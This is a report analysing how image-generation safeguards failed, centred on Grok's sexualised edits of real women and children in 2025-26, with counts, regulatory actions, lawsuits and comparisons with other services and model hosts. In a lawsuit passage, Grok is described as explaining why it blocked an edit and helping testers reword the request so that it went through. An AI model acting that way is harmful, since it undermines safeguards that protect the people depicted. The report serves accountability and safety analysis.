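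Authorised testing comes closest to measuring the real risk, but a tester who fails to produce CSAM has shown only that the methods they tried didn't work at the time. Offenders develop new methods and providers replace their models, so testers would have to repeat the work after each major change.

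## How Grok's blocks failed in December 2025 and January 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that can also generate and edit pictures. At the end of 2025, people could use it through Grok's public account on the social network X, which xAI owned, or privately through a separate app and website. xAI also sells developers access to its models through an API.

In 2025 xAI added an adult setting, "Spicy" mode, to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Oregon's attorney general later said in a lawsuit that a user on the website or in the app could generate an image from a written prompt and then choose a preset that turned it into a sexualised video clip, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued*. Oregon and Virginia also allege that the mode could turn a photograph of a real person into a nude image or video, as NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon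 Sue Musk's SpaceX* reports.

X's safety team says that people who tried to make CSAM or non-consensual sexual images with Grok Imagine were violating the terms of service.

The filters on X seem to have targeted nudity. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to show people from photographs in revealing clothes. A nudity filter doesn't stop bikini edits, as explained in the section on consent.

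### From an edit button to millions of posts

X added a photo-editing button in late December 2025. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, which relays the news agency AFP, dates the launch to just before Christmas, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, dates it to 29 December. The button worked on any picture on the platform, including those that other people had posted of themselves. Users could also send a request to Grok's account, which then posted the altered image publicly.

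One of the first reported images of minors, dated 28 December, showed two girls in sexualised clothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that these details come from an "apology" Grok wrote at a user's request. According to the apology, the girls were aged 12 to 16 and xAI was reviewing the matter. A chatbot can generate such a claim whether or not it is true, so this was not a statement from xAI. On 2 January, Ars Technica still could not reach the company or find any official acknowledgement.

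Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The targets included musicians, actresses and people who appeared to be ordinary users of X.

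Musk first reacted publicly by laughing at the images, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. In mid-January he denied knowing of any "naked underage images" made by Grok and put the number at "literally zero", Sherwood News reported. His denial covered only naked images, but most of the complaints were about minors and adults shown in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothing.

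### How the CCDH arrived at 23,000 images of children

The most widely cited figures come from the CCDH, which estimated that Grok's account posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The CCDH extrapolated both figures from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4,621,335 posts with images that the account published in those 11 days.

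An AI tool identified the sexualised images in the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995, or 65%. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. The estimates follow from simple multiplication:

```
All sexualised images:    12,995 / 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 3,002,712
Appearing to show minors:    101 / 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈    23,338
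```

Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 posts. Another random sample of the same size would have contained a somewhat different number of children. For a count this small, the usual 95% margin is about twice its square root:

```
Margin:              1.96 × √101      ≈ 20 images
Range in sample:     101 − 20 to 101 + 20, or 81 to 121
Range on X:          81 × 231 to 121 × 231
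                     ≈ 19,000 to 28,000
```

The same calculation for all sexualised images gives about 2.95 to 3.05 million. This range is much narrower relative to the total because it is based on a much larger count, 12,995.

These ranges account only for sampling error. They assume that the researchers classified every sampled image correctly, and mistakes would affect the smaller estimate far more. If the AI tool had wrongly labelled one image in 400 as a sexualised child, 50 of the 101 would be mistakes, whereas 50 mistakes among the 12,995 would hardly matter. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the figures came from a "manually reviewed" sample, which is reassuring if people looked at all 101 images. Even then, reviewers had to guess ages from appearance.

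The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling. The CCDH counted photorealistic images of people that showed sexual positions, sexual fluids, or underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A swimwear brand's advertisement would count if Grok had changed its background. The researchers also didn't examine the prompts, so they couldn't distinguish edits of real photographs from pictures of invented people, or tell whether a photograph was already sexualised before the edit.

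The three million is therefore not an estimate of NCII, and the 23,000 is not an estimate of CSAM in the legal sense, since a picture of a child in a swimsuit may be lawful. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding when she writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, because that figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and the study did not assess legality.

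One of the 101 images was a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered, at a user's request, to show her in a bikini. That edit might not count as CSAM under a strict legal definition, but a provider has no good reason to allow it. X was also slow to remove such pictures. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 were still public, and some that X had taken down were still available at their direct web addresses.

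### Two other counts

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through one model that detected women and another that detected sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The CCDH's higher figure of 65% is unsurprising, since the CCDH also counted men and children and used a broad definition.

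*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, published by the European non-profit AI Forensics on 5 January 2026, covers more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images, or at least 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. AI Forensics researchers reviewed this group themselves and identified 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, including some very young children.

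Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of the CCDH's rate. Applied to all 4.6 million posts, it would give about 7,000 images instead of 23,000. AI Forensics collected its images earlier and used a narrower criterion, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the difference is far larger than the CCDH's sampling range, so any single estimate is uncertain by a factor of several. Both rates imply that thousands of sexualised images of apparent minors reached a public website.

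### The paid limit of 9 January and the block of 14 January

On 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January), and the number of images fell sharply. Requiring payment probably deters some people because it ties requests to a card, and it makes offenders easier to trace, but it doesn't screen the requests themselves. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that Virginia alleges subscribers could still produce the same images. For five days, X controlled access to photo editing with a permission tier, although the abuse called for a fixed block.

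The second change came closer to a fixed block. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, according to Holyrood. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes how X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothes in places where that is illegal.

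The rule on edits was supposed to apply worldwide, but the rule on newly generated pictures depended on the user's location. A woman famous enough for the model to draw from her name alone therefore had protection only in some countries. Location-based blocking may satisfy each country's law, but it does little to protect the woman in the picture if someone generates it in a country without the block and posts it online.

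X had also moved its line from nudity to revealing clothing. This is a much better rule for photographs of strangers, but "revealing" is vague. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in other swimwear and close-fitting clothes. A rule that compares the edit with the original photograph, as suggested earlier for swimwear, would have covered those pictures too.

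### What testers found after the restrictions

The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website, where Conger and colleagues reported that users could still make sexual content in private. Engadget reported that the app continued to undress real people in pictures. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had already linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

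In early February, Reuters tested Grok again and found that it still generated sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters stated in their requests that the subjects had not consented. A photograph can't show a lack of consent, but a prompt check could have blocked these requests based on their text alone.

Investigators for Virginia's attorney general also report that, when they used a test account, Grok sometimes blocked an edit and then carried out much the same instruction when it was reworded. When they asked about a block, the chatbot identified what had triggered it, helped them write another request and fulfilled it. These are allegations in a lawsuit that the court has not tested. If they are accurate, the block depended too much on wording, and the chatbot disclosed the information that OpenAI withholds from its error messages.

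The table summarises the position after 14 January.

| Where people used Grok | Restriction | What testers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's account on X | Subscribers only; no edits of real people into revealing clothing | Most bikini requests ignored, some similar edits still made |
| Grok app and website | January restrictions on X did not extend here | Sexual content still available in private |
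| xAI's developer API | Not established by these tests | Not established by these tests |

In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. Old files can remain on a server after a company has fixed its generator, so this is evidence of poor removal and only indirectly of poor blocking.

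### Which safeguards failed

Outsiders can see which images got through, but not which checks xAI ran on them. Still, the evidence suggests that some layers are more likely to have failed than others.

According to X, its written policy prohibited child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. If so, the written policy was not the main problem. But the rule that the software enforced against nudity did not cover underwear or bikinis, so even a perfect nudity detector would have let millions of the images through. X announced a new restriction on 14 January to close this gap.

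The check on edits was inadequate. A rule against sexual edits of any photograph of a person, described in the section on consent, would have stopped most of the undressing requests. Virginia complains that Grok never asked users whether an uploaded photograph showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. Asking would have achieved little, because an abuser can lie. Hash matching was largely irrelevant, since users started from ordinary pictures that nobody had reason to put on a hash list.

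Age checks also failed, even in easy cases. Distinguishing a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old is hard for an age classifier, but AI Forensics found images of children who appeared to be under five. Either xAI had no effective age check on these edits, or the check acted only on images that another filter had already classified as nude. The second explanation would fit Grok's refusal of nudity but not swimwear, though only xAI could confirm it.

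The output check was the last chance to stop an image from being published. Conger and colleagues later found the images with automated models, and they link to OpenAI's moderation guide, which suggests that one of these was the free moderation endpoint described earlier. X could have run a comparable model before each post. It would have made mistakes, but holding back a doubtful picture for a few minutes does little harm compared with publishing it to the whole platform.

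Finally, the company applied its restrictions unevenly. By mid-January its engineers could block at least some abusive edits on X, but they left the app and the website more permissive. The company chose where to apply the safeguard, and the difficulty of classifying images doesn't explain that choice.

Spicy mode's role is harder to establish. Oregon describes it as a feature of the app and website, whereas most of the counted images came from Grok's account on X. As the sections on classifiers and consent explained, an adult mode makes a company loosen the nudity filter that would otherwise catch some abusive images, but most of the images on X would have passed a nudity filter anyway. In a joint letter, 35 attorneys general treated the mode as part of a deliberate design, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. This doesn't show that Spicy mode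 produced the images on X, though it may be a fair criticism of the company's priorities.

The users whom Conger and colleagues describe simply asked for what they wanted, in public, and Grok's account posted the results. The X safety team blames users who it says were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some surely were, but this is a weak explanation for what happened in January.

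### Refusals, private images and the API

No one outside the company knows how many requests Grok refused, so outsiders can't calculate the filters' recall. Suppose the true number of sexualised images of apparent minors was 23,000. The safeguards would have stopped half of the requests for such images if users made 46,000, and 99% if they made 2.3 million.

The counts also leave out everything people made in the app and on the website. Researchers could measure the failure on X because Grok's account published its output. When a service returns a picture only to the person who requested it, researchers have no public record to sample, and the same weakness could go unnoticed for much longer.

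The counts and tests described above cover xAI's consumer products. They don't establish whether customers of its developer API, the product most like the other services in this reference, faced the same blocks, weaker ones or stricter ones. The products may share a model, but the restrictions of 14 January were rules for a particular account on X, and xAI would have had to apply them to the API separately. A business that builds on the API should ask xAI which checks run on its requests and whether any setting affects them.

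### What regulators did

Governments reacted within days. By 6 January, Britain's technology minister had demanded urgent action, the European Commission had denounced Grok, and officials in France, India and Malaysia had begun looking into it, according to Fortune (2026). India sent X a formal notice, French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

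The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to block a site. On 14 October, Ofcom announced in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that it would now focus the case on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. It dropped the part about children's access to pornography for the time being, after X fixed a fault in its age gates that was unrelated to Grok.

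Nine months into the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding. Its investigation also covers X as a service where users share content with each other, which is a different issue from image generation in Grok's standalone app. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The inquiry was still pending on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of existing rules. She argues that the Act's framework for systemic risks should have helped prevent the scandal. A company that considers how people might misuse a photo editor before launching it has a reason to build in checks.

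AFP links the EU's new ban on nudification systems directly to Grok. However, the ban generally doesn't cover realistic edits that put someone in an ordinary bikini, even though such edits were part of what prompted it.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter on January 16, as announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The letter from the 35 attorneys general, led by North Carolina, followed a week later, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

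They asked how xAI would stop Grok from making NCII and CSAM, remove what it had already made and act against the users responsible. They also wanted X to let every user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That control would protect pictures in a person's own posts, but an abuser could still save one and upload it from another account.

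### Lawsuits against the company and by it

The later lawsuits name different defendants for the same product because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

More than a dozen people have sued over sexual images of themselves, some of which showed them as minors. Three teenagers in Tennessee say in their lawsuit that abusers used yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of them. In Britain, the MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. The company replies that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's privacy. That argument is a poor basis for designing a filter, though a court may accept it as a point of privacy law, because obvious fakes also harm the people they depict.

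Government plaintiffs have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Baltimore sued on 24 March, arguing that the companies had promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026). The city is asking for civil penalties and a court order (City of Baltimore, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November. Virginia alleges that X misled consumers about what the January restrictions would prevent, since the app and website could still produce non-consensual images. The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. The courts had not ruled on either state's allegations when the cases were reported. The deception claim is relevant to any provider that advertises a block as permanent, because plaintiffs need to show only that the company deceived customers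 about its safeguards, not that it made an illegal image.

On the day the states sued, the X safety team wrote that CSAM and nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok, and that the team would "keep testing and adjusting those protections", according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*.

In July 2026, xAI also sued a man who it said had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). By November it was suing at least two people in the United States. Such suits may deter others, but they begin after the images have been made.

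Later in July, xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general to challenge the first state law against nudification technology. The company argues that the law is too broad and infringes free speech, according to *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* (Griffith, 2026). A company can consistently oppose a broad statute and still block these images, but its own safeguards then have to provide the protection that the statute would have provided.

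## Failures at other image services and at hosts of open-weight models

Most image services don't publish their output as Grok's account did, so evidence of their failures comes from journalists' tests, forum posts and leaked files. This evidence is more limited, but it covers more companies, including some that sell access to models they didn't build.

### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

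In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the forum 4chan and a channel on the messaging app Telegram, where people used Microsoft's Designer to make sexual images of celebrities. Designer was a free online tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, according to VentureBeat, so its users didn't need a paid or approved account.

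Microsoft's investigation couldn't confirm that the Taylor Swift images on X came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. There is stronger evidence that people used the tool to make sexual images of celebrities, and Microsoft changed the product after 404 Media reported this use.

Microsoft replied that its code of conduct already prohibited adult and non-consensual intimate content, and that users who repeatedly tried to make it could lose access. Like xAI, Microsoft had a written rule that its software didn't reliably enforce.

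According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Microsoft's new protections included stronger prompt filtering, which suggests that the prompt check had failed. An explicit image also has to get past any output check before a user sees it, so Designer's output check, if it had one, must have failed too. Stronger prompt filtering wouldn't fix a failed or missing output check.

The case also shows that a company can't assume the model's developer has dealt with the problem. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL-E models from depicting public figures, yet people got sexual images of celebrities from Microsoft Designer, which was built on one of those models. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safeguard failed or worked differently in Designer.

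### Bikini edits in ChatGPT and Gemini

In December 2025, *WIRED* reported that people were using Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit exchange in which one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and another replied with an altered version. *WIRED* also obtained such edits in its own limited tests. Reddit removed the request and the image, and banned the forum where they had appeared.

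In response, Google cited its ban on sexually explicit content, which an ordinary bikini picture may not break. OpenAI acknowledged that it had loosened some safeguards that year for adult bodies in non-sexual situations. It said its policy still prohibited altering another person's likeness without consent, and that it banned accounts for making explicit deepfakes.

OpenAI's answer suggests that looser limits on adult bodies were a likely cause, since they also make abusive edits easier unless a separate rule covers photographs of real people. The check on edits was probably the weak point.

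Both companies did better the following month in the Reuters test described in the previous section, which the Irish Examiner reported in *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request, while Grok fulfilled 74 of the 98 it received.

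The Reuters requests were easier to refuse because the reporters stated that the people shown hadn't consented. ChatGPT cited the lack of consent in one of its refusals. A real abuser has no reason to mention that the person hasn't consented, so the system has to refuse based on the edit itself. OpenAI and Google may also have tightened their filters after *WIRED*'s report.

Reuters doesn't say how many requests it sent to the other chatbots. Even if each had refused all 98 requests, its true failure rate could still have been about 3%.

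Eight US senators cited *WIRED*'s findings in a letter to the heads of Alphabet, Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Reddit (*Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media*, 2026). They asked whether the companies' definitions of NCII explicitly covered suggestive images without nudity, and what they did to block prompts and edits that produce such images. They also told the companies to preserve internal risk assessments and enforcement guidance. The senators didn't write to OpenAI, perhaps because their main concern was social media.

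### What two exposed databases contained

The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found two unprotected databases belonging to small image services. *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach* (Fowler, 2025) describes one containing 93,485 images and log files from a company that offered face swaps and nudification. *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) describes the other, which contained 1,099,985 images and videos from an adults-only service that sold coins and subscriptions.

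Fowler examined a limited sample of each database. Nearly everything he saw was pornographic, and both samples included what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of minors. The second sample also contained unaltered photographs of real people, which users may have uploaded for editing.

The first service banned explicit images of children, "at least on paper", as Fowler put it. He found no explicit mention of minors or non-consensual images in the second service's terms.

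These samples can't show what share of either database was abusive, because Fowler didn't choose the files at random. He also had to judge ages by appearance, and he kept no copies of potentially illegal images for others to check.

It is also unclear whether users of the first service received the images, since a company can generate and store a picture but then withhold it. If the images were what they appeared to be, the checks before generation had failed, but the files don't show whether an output check caught any of them.

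The first company had also stored users' prompts with links to the resulting images, so it had the records it needed to look for abuse. Both companies sold adult content, so they couldn't use a general nudity filter as a backup against CSAM.

The first company never replied to Fowler, but the database soon became inaccessible and the company's websites went offline several days later. Fowler reported the second database to NCMEC. The second company promised a full investigation. According to SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes*, its operator told *WIRED* that it did not tolerate CSAM, and its websites and apps also went offline. Google had removed one of the apps from its store earlier that year for breaking its rules on sexually explicit content.

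### Why failures on approved tiers rarely become public

The table shows who could use each service and which safeguard probably failed.

| Case | Who had access | Safeguard that probably failed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer, January 2024 | Users of a free tool | Prompt check and any output check |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, December 2025 | Chatbot users | Check on clothing edits |
| First exposed database, 2025 | Users of an adult service | CSAM checks before generation |
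| Second exposed database, 2025 | Users of a paid adult service | CSAM checks before generation |

Neither these cases nor the Grok case includes a verified failure on an enterprise or approved-access tier. This is only weak evidence that those tiers are safe. Providers may vet approved customers more carefully, which should reduce abuse, but abuse on those tiers would also be much harder for outsiders to discover.

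A journalist can open an ordinary chatbot account in minutes, but getting approval to turn off a filter may require a real business, a stated purpose and a contract. Even with approval, the journalist could test only their own account, and couldn't lawfully test whether it would produce CSAM.

Providers also have little reason to announce abuse they detect by a business customer's users. OpenAI sends feedback to the developer and can use end-user codes to help the developer find the person responsible. If OpenAI also reports the person to NCMEC, that report isn't public either. Customers with special retention terms may leave few records to examine later.

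The public would therefore probably learn of such a failure only through a leak, a court case or a customer's disclosure. Providers could publish the number of CSAM detections and confirmed failures for each tier without naming customers.

### What stays on when a host's safety checker is off

Some customers want to use an open-weight model without buying and maintaining the hardware, so they pay a hosting company to run the model and give them access through an API. The host handles every request, so it could apply a fixed block even though it didn't build the model.

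Many image models come with a safety checker that looks for nudity and other unsafe content in the finished picture. Replicate's *Safety checking* says the host keeps the checker on when people use two popular model families through its website, but lets API customers switch it off. Replicate gives false positives as the reason and suggests that customers can use their own checker or an outside service instead.

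Replicate describes the checker as a way to protect users from generating unsafe content, a reasonable purpose for a tool that might show them explicit pictures they did not ask for. A block on CSAM or NCII is meant to protect the people depicted from users who want such images.

The page doesn't identify any technical block that remains when the checker is off, and refers customers to the terms of service. Replicate's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids illegal activity, harassment and abuse, and lets the company suspend or close accounts. Replicate may run other checks it doesn't describe there, but a customer can't infer that they exist from a ban in a contract.

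each::labs, another company that provides models through an API, is more explicit. It also lets customers turn off the safety checker on some models, but warns that this "never turns off child-safety rules". It can refuse or report a request whatever the customer's settings.

This is closer to a fixed block for CSAM, although each::labs doesn't explain on that page how it detects violations or what share it catches. It also doesn't mention NCII in the warning. The company has no general filter for sexual content beyond the one supplied with the model, so turning that filter off may remove much of the protection for adults in photographs.

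Some models on each::labs don't support the checker setting and ignore it without returning an error. A business therefore can't assume that turning the checker on had any effect, and has to find out which models support the setting.

The host fal describes a wider set of safeguards in *Trust & Safety*. It says it uses hash matching for CSAM across its platform, in partnership with NCMEC and Thorn, and has begun joining StopNCII as an industry partner. It also uses OpenAI's moderation model and has a process for investigating violations and hearing appeals.

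Platform-wide hash matching is valuable because it doesn't depend on each customer installing it. But it can't recognise newly generated images, and OpenAI's moderation model doesn't score pictures for sexual content involving minors. On its page, fal doesn't mention a dedicated classifier for new CSAM, though it may use one. Nor does it explain there which checks stay on if a customer loosens a model's safety setting.

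fal's work with StopNCII could bring a victim-built hash list to an image API, something the larger providers' customer documentation doesn't mention. fal describes the list's purpose as preventing people from sharing known images again. To protect a victim from further edits, the host would also have to check uploads before generation.

### Who is responsible for which check

Who controls the checks depends on where the model runs. If a reseller forwards a request to a closed model on the developer's servers, the developer's fixed block remains in place even if the reseller's filter is turned off. If a host runs an open-weight model on its own servers, there may be no such block behind the host's filter.

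The table shows which company can stop a request in each arrangement, whether or not it actually has suitable filters.

| How the business gets the model | Model developer | Host or reseller | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an open-weight model itself | Can clean the training data before release, but can't block requests | None involved | Controls every check |
| Uses an open-weight model through a host | Can clean the training data before release, but can't block requests | Can check prompts, uploads and outputs | Can add checks and ban its own users |
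| Uses a closed model through a reseller | Can check prompts, uploads and outputs | Can add checks and ban customers | Can add checks and ban its own users |

The same company can occupy more than one of these positions. For example, fal lists open-weight models alongside closed image models from OpenAI and Google. A buyer therefore has to ask about each model, because a good answer for one may not apply to another.

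A reseller also makes it harder to trace an abuser. OpenAI can see the reseller's account, but it may not know which business sent the request or which of that business's users typed the prompt. The end-user code solves this only if each company passes it along unchanged. each::labs refers its customers to requirements for safety identifiers, which suggests it expects them to help with this tracing.

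If a reseller sends one code for each business instead of one for each end user, OpenAI can identify the business but not the person, and the reseller may have to suspend the whole business while it investigates.

OpenAI also expects developers to do more than rely on its filters. For products that generate or edit images, which it considers more exposed to risk, it recommends a risk assessment before launch, several kinds of detection, rate limits, and regular testing.

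The law is less clear about how responsibility is divided. Ding and colleagues reviewed US federal law and 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, and note that several states criminalise creating such images but don't clearly or consistently define who counts as the creator. That could be only the person who typed the prompt, or it could also include the business that sold the app or the host that ran the model.

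Contracts can clarify who pays for a failure, but they don't prevent it. The company running the model is best placed to apply a fixed block, because every request passes through its servers. For open-weight models, that company is the host. A host can still let customers switch off a nudity filter that makes too many mistakes, as long as it keeps separate checks for CSAM and for sexual edits of real people.

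### How much abuse comes from open-weight models

Ding and colleagues drew on more than 100 sources to identify 11 categories of technology behind AI-generated NCII, including training datasets, models, apps, app stores, search engines and payment processors. A fixed block in an API acts at only one part of this system, when someone uses a model to create an image.

The map includes both open-weight and closed models but doesn't measure how many abusive images come from each. The best available figures are in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), the 4chan study that Mai and colleagues cited for its finding that most targets weren't celebrities.

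The researchers collected 41 days of posts (27 January to 8 March 2026) from a board where users ask others to make sexual images of particular people. They used automated detectors to select the sexually explicit images that AI had generated or altered. They counted all the videos they could process, after finding that more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. This gave 15,902 images and 8,203 videos, or 24,105 items.

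They then used a commercial classifier to estimate which model had produced each item. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. With the second most common family of each kind, which also has open weights, the shares rise to 57.7% and 73.8%. These percentages give a rough minimum for the whole collection:

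```
Images from the two families:   0.577 × 13,539            ≈ 7,812
Videos from the two families:   0.738 × 8,203             ≈ 6,054
Share of all items:             (7,812 + 6,054) / 24,105  ≈ 58%
```

The researchers didn't try to identify the model behind another 2,363 images, about 10% of the total, because these were partial edits of real photographs and the classifier often mistook such images for unaltered ones. The remaining third came from other models, which could be open or closed. If the classifier's attributions are right, open-weight models produced at least 58% of the items. Their share could be close to 100% if they also made the partial edits and most of the rest.

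Someone could use an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion or Wan on their own computer or through a host's API, and the classifier can't distinguish the two. The 58% is therefore an estimate of how much came from these models by either route, and some of it may have passed through companies that could have blocked it.

The study also tends to miss the failures most common at closed services. Its first detector kept only sexually explicit images, so it would have discarded most bikini edits like those from ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers saw few cases of people getting around the restrictions of general-purpose platforms, but this may be partly because people who use a specialist board prefer models that don't refuse.

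A closed service with weak blocks can still cause harm on a much larger scale, because it is easy to use and widely available. The 4chan board averaged about 590 items a day, while the CCDH's estimate for Grok works out at about 273,000 sexualised images a day. The counts use very different definitions, however, and many of Grok's images were less explicit.

Blocks at large providers are still worthwhile because they stop people who would use a convenient chatbot but wouldn't set up a model themselves. They do little to stop the small group of skilled producers that the 4chan board depended on, the most active of whom made 780 items.

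Removing harmful models from public sites has also had limited success. Cui and colleagues found that one archive supplied nearly all the sexual fine-tuned models shared on the board. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available elsewhere. They conclude that hosting sites should focus on stopping such models before publication.

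People can also try to protect their own photographs by adding nearly invisible noise meant to disrupt later edits. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods against nudification, using images of invented adults. Only one worked, and only in a single configuration that required the defender to predict exactly which part of the picture an abuser would edit.
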